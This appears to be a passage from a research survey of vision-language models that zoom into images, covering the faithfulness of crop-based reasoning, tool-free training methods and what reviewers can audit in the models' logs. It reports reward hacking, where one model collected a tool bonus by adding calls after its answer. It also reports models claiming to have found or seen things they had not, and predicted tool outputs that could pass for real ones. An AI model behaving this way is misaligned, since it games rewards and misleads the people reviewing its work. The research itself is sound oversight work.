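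Without the cold start, false claims return to 96.3%, even with the new questions, the selection and the bonus. With the cold start but neither selection nor the bonus, recognition accuracy is already 91.9%. Adding both raises this by 2.6 points, while the cold start makes a difference of more than 40 points.

The cold start directly teaches the behaviour that the test measures. After every crop in its 1,000 examples, the text describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is fully, partly or not visible. A judge model wrote this text and checked each reply against its crop. Zhao and colleagues say a model can learn faithfulness from the right data "without directly supervising the reasoning process", which is true of their reinforcement learning but not of their cold start.

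These results count against the simplest form of the paper's hypothesis, that false claims come only from questions that don't need a zoom. If that were true, training on questions that do need one should have prevented false claims without any cold start. Selection has a clearer effect on accuracy with the largest pictures. Together with the bonus, it raises the HR-Bench 8K score by 5.4 points but leaves the V\* score unchanged.

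The choice of questions might still help a model keep a truthful habit it has already learned. In the DeepEyes replication, false claims became more common as training went on, and the same might happen to a model with a good cold start if its questions were too easy. Testing this would require measuring recognition right after the cold start and again after training on easy questions. The researchers don't report the first measurement. The closest they came to the second was training a version on DeepEyes's questions, but its tool use fell below 1% by step 13, leaving almost no crops to read.

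FaithTwI's instructions also tell it to check whether each crop contains the detail it was looking for. The older models ran with their own prompts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the instructions alone can't be enough, because the version without a cold start had them too.

The unanswerable questions matter most when a model should decline to answer. On HaloQuest, a test of whether models invent things about a picture, FaithTwI scored 70.7% and CodeV 62.2%. When FaithTwI was trained without unanswerable questions, its score fell to 31.7%. The version with selection but no bonus scored 56.7%, lower than the 62.0% for the version with neither.

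### What the recognition test leaves out

The test covers only the first crop, on one benchmark. Most random crops are probably easy to reject, while a near miss might show a similar cart or part of the right one. Only 22 of FaithTwI's own crops missed the target, and it wrongly reported the target as present in four of them (18.2%).

A response can also pass the test while misdescribing the target. If the crop shows the green cart and the model writes that it sees a red one, the response still passes because the model correctly recognised that the cart is there. The 94.5% therefore measures only one part of truthful reading, which is whether the model can tell that the target is present.

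The test also doesn't measure causal use, which Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues examined in the older models. When FaithTwI receives a random first crop, it usually zooms again, gets a real crop and then answers. Researchers would have to replace every crop in the rollout to find out whether the answer depends on them.

When FaithTwI's own first crop misses, it often fails more usefully than the older models. It zooms again, and in 48.5% of these cases it ends by stating that the question can't be answered. This lowers its score, since every V\* question has an answer, but it lets the user know that the search failed. In the same situation, DeepEyes usually gives an answer and writes as if it had found the target.

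## Zooming without Zooming and Tool-to-Self: training models to do without the tool

FaithTwI usually reports correctly whether a crop shows its target, but every crop slows the answer. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* reports that a model needs about half a second to process each returned image, while running the code takes only 15% of the total time. According to *Scaffolding Minds* (2026), methods that call tools or generate images as they reason take 76% to 277% longer than the base model. Methods that keep their intermediate steps as internal vectors add only 2–8%, but they leave nothing a person can look at.

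Using the tool takes extra time but often adds little accuracy, because models keep much of the gain from training without it. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) found that access to the tool added only 2.0 points to DeepEyes's average over four benchmarks and 0.6 to Thyme's. Several groups have therefore trained models to answer without a tool.

### Answers from crops, questions about whole pictures

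Wei and colleagues zoom only when they make the training data. With the street photograph, it would go like this:

1. One model lists the objects in the picture and another draws a box around each. A program keeps the boxes that cover less than 10% of the picture.
2. A large model receives only the crop of the cart, at twice its original size, and writes questions about it, such as "What is the color of the cart?"
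3. Two large models answer from the crop, four times each. The program keeps the question if at least seven of the eight answers agree.
4. The program draws the box on the full photograph and adds a note to the question that restricts it to that box.
5. It discards the question if a smaller model can already answer it from the marked photograph in more than two of four attempts.

This produced 74,000 questions. During training, the model answers them from the whole marked photograph and receives a reward for correct answers. The training uses no tool or cold start. The test photographs have no boxes.

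The boxes prevent ambiguity. In one example, a crop shows three tennis balls but the full picture shows four, so without a box, "how many?" has two right answers. The boxes also seem to help the model learn where to look. In a trial with 10,000 questions, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 70.9% with the boxes, 68.0% without them, and 66.9% when the large models worked from full pictures instead of crops.

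Wei and colleagues call the trained models ZwZ. The table compares them with other models, in percent. The last column averages the four benchmarks.

| Model | Zooms | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld (English) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 (7B) | Yes | 88.2 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
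| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on DeepEyes questions | No | 88.5 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Thyme questions | No | 91.6 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| ZwZ-8B | No | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |

ZwZ-7B roughly ties with Mini-o3, which has the same starting model. ZwZ-8B scores 2.8 points higher than its starting model does with a zoom tool, and runs around ten times as fast as the zooming models. But the starting model had no extra training, and training on the DeepEyes or Thyme questions gives most of the improvement. On these benchmarks, practice at answering detailed questions directly seems to matter more than whether the answers came from crops.

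The crop-based answers made a larger difference on ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions about small details. ZwZ-8B scored 58.1%, compared with 45.8% after training on the DeepEyes questions. But Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench with the same method as their training data, which probably favours their model.

Close-ups also still helped ZwZ-8B on ZoomBench after training. Its score rose from 58.1% to 73.4% when it received only the correct crop. That 15-point gap is smaller than the starting model's 25-point gap, but a good zoom could still help on many questions.

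### Tool-to-Self withdraws the tool during training

In *Tool-to-Self*, a model first uses tools and then learns to predict what they would have returned. One tool reads text, another converts a chart into a table, and a third locates objects and crops them. The starting model is again Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

For the cold start, the developers look for questions that the model gets wrong alone but right when given the tool's output. A larger model turns these into example rollouts. The training loss includes the tool's output, so the model learns to write that output itself. Zhang and colleagues excluded such output from Thyme's training because the model began to make up results, but here the model is meant to produce the result without the tool.

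During reinforcement learning, a program decides at random whether to run each tool call. At first it runs every call, and over the first 500 of 600 steps the probability falls steadily to zero. When the program withholds the tool, the model writes a predicted result and continues from that. The real tool still runs in the background, and a consistency reward compares its output with the prediction:

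$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{obs}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ scores the answer, and $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the average similarity between predicted and real outputs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and similarity runs from 0 to 1. A correct answer with a prediction that scores 0.9 then earns 1.45. If the prediction is completely invented, the correct answer earns 1, the same as without a tool call, so the reward favours accurate predictions but doesn't penalise invented ones.

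$R_{\text{obs}}$ also works as a tool bonus, because only a rollout with a withheld call can earn it. This may help explain why the model kept requesting tools after the program stopped running them.

The last component is self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that receives the real tool output. The copy assigns probabilities to each next token of the model's rollout, and training moves the model's own probabilities towards these, but only if the copy reaches the correct answer. This teaches the model to reason as if it had received the real output, whereas the consistency reward teaches it to predict that output.

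The table shows what each component contributed. The score is the mean of three averages, for perception, reasoning and general understanding.

| Version | Score (%) | Similarity to real output |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without tools | 70.8 | – |
| No prediction in the cold start | 71.5 | 0.486 |
| No consistency reward | 73.0 | 0.618 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.721 |
| Tool removed all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.665 |
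| Full method | 74.3 | 0.783 |

The finished model runs 3.6 times as fast as it does with real tools. The largest gain over GRPO without tools is on V\*, where it scores 85.2% against 73.3%. This comparison overstates the gain, because the GRPO run ended below the starting model's 78.5%. Mini-o3 does better on V\*, and Thyme and DeepEyesV2 do better at reading text.

Users save time with this method, but developers don't. They need all three tools throughout training, including for the calls whose results they withhold.

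### What the encoder has already lost

Training cannot teach a model to recover the detail that an 8K photograph loses when it is shrunk to fit the token limit. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) lists this loss as one of the main reasons models do worse on large pictures.

*Tool-to-Self* tests for this by shrinking the picture to the size that the encoder receives, enlarging it again, and running the tool on the result. If the tool's output still leads to the right answer, the evidence survived the shrinking and the model could in principle learn to find it. If not, the model needs the original file. For example, an 8K photograph of a street might pass the test when the question is about the colour of a cart, but fail when it is about the number on the cart's licence plate.

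To find out whether this matters in training, the developers trained one model with tools and one without, then tested both without tools. They measured the share of questions that only the tool-trained model answered correctly. Where the evidence survived, this share peaked at about 19% and ended at 14%. Where it didn't, the share stayed near 2%, but it rose nearly to the first group's level when the developers increased the resolution of the whole picture.

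The 2% probably understates the noise in this measure. Two separately trained models will disagree by chance on questions that both have the evidence to answer, and much less often on questions that neither can answer. The effect of resolution is more convincing because the questions stay the same and only the detail changes.

A zoom can help even when it reveals nothing new. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) reports gains of 11–15 points from zooms that added no pixels. Training might replace that kind of help, but it can't supply details missing from the model's input, such as digits on a license plate.

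Tool-to-Self raises the image resolution for such questions where possible and discards the rest. This avoids training the model to guess, but the model may get little practice at admitting that it can't read something. FaithTwI's training included unanswerable questions to provide that practice.

### "I can now see"

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking without Images*, train a model to describe zooming into an image without any program cropping it. When asked which side of a river a suitcase is on, the model writes that it mentally zooms into the left bank, and then "I can now see a person standing near a black metal railing".

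The method, Imagine-OPD, resembles the self-distillation in Tool-to-Self. The teacher is a fixed copy of the model that receives the correct answer and crops of the annotated evidence, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Vision-OPD* (2026) also uses a teacher that receives the crop. The 4-billion-parameter Imagine-OPD model improved from 80.1% to 88.0% on V\*, and runs 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as models that zoom. When the teacher received the answer but no crops, the score reached only 82.2%, so most of the improvement depended on the crops.

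The text is still poor evidence of what the model saw. The phrase "I can now see" comes from an example in the prompt, and the copy is instructed to use the crops without mentioning them. Cai and colleagues found that the share of the model's question-related attention falling on the annotated evidence rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, but they did not measure whether the imagined descriptions were true.

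### Copies that inspect the crop and report in text

*Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the crop but has the main model send a box and a question to a copy of itself. The copy receives only that crop and the question, and the main model gets back only a text reply. For the cart, the reply might be "The cart is green."

The reward follows DeepEyes. A correct answer earns 0.8, plus a bonus of 1.2 if the model called a copy before answering. When the bonus did not depend on timing, the model learned by step 20 to collect it by adding calls after its final answer. Requiring the call to come before the answer stops this, but the model can still settle on its answer before it calls a copy.

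The system scored 91.6% on V\* and 77.0% on HR-Bench 4K, compared with 88.0% and 75.1% for DeepEyes. Yang and colleagues report that training took about 75% fewer GPU hours, which they attribute to the text-only reasoning. But they used 448 rollouts per step where DeepEyes used 4,096, which could account for the reduction by itself. They also left out DeepEyes's reasoning questions. With those included, the system scored 74.4% on HR-Bench 4K, slightly below DeepEyes.

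### What remains in the log

For the question about the cart, ZwZ outputs only its text and its answer. A reviewer can look at the photograph but has no record of which part of it the model used.

A model trained with Tool-to-Self may write a tool request followed by a result it predicted itself. A reviewer who didn't know the tools were off could easily mistake the prediction for real tool output. The average similarity of 0.783 doesn't show which predictions are wrong, but the request specifies the tool and its inputs, so a reviewer could run the real tool and compare. Imagine-OPD's descriptions are harder to check because they come without coordinates.

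The self-calling agent's record contains a box, a question and a written reply. A program can reproduce the crop if it also applies the automatic enlargement, which turns the 200-by-200 box around the cart into about 302 by 269 pixels. The reply is in one way better evidence than DeepEyes's text, because the copy that writes it never receives the rest of the photograph and so can't use it to describe the cart. The copy could still guess, or repeat a colour that the main model put in the question. The main model may also ignore the reply, because it has the photograph. A researcher could test this by changing "green" to "red" in the reply and seeing whether the main model's answer changes, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

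A reviewer loses little when DeepEyes's crops disappear, because most of them were never good evidence for its answers. A tool-free model that is just as accurate is faster and doesn't mislead the reviewer with crops that had no effect on its answer. The loss is larger for Mini-o3 or FaithTwI, because their crops often affect what they write next, and a researcher can test this by replacing a crop.

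Researchers can still test a tool-free model by editing the photograph. *Tiny Evidence Region Localization with Selective Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) blurs only the region with the evidence and compares the answers before and after. If the model still answers "green" after the cart is blurred, the answer probably came from a guess or from something else in the picture. The test requires knowing where the evidence is. A changed answer shows that the region mattered, but not what information the model used from it.

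Wei and colleagues suggest that future models should answer directly by default and call a tool mainly when it would bring in new information. Such a model would zoom in on the licence plate in the 8K photograph but not on the cart. It would produce fewer crops to check, but they would be for questions that a model without the tool can only guess at.
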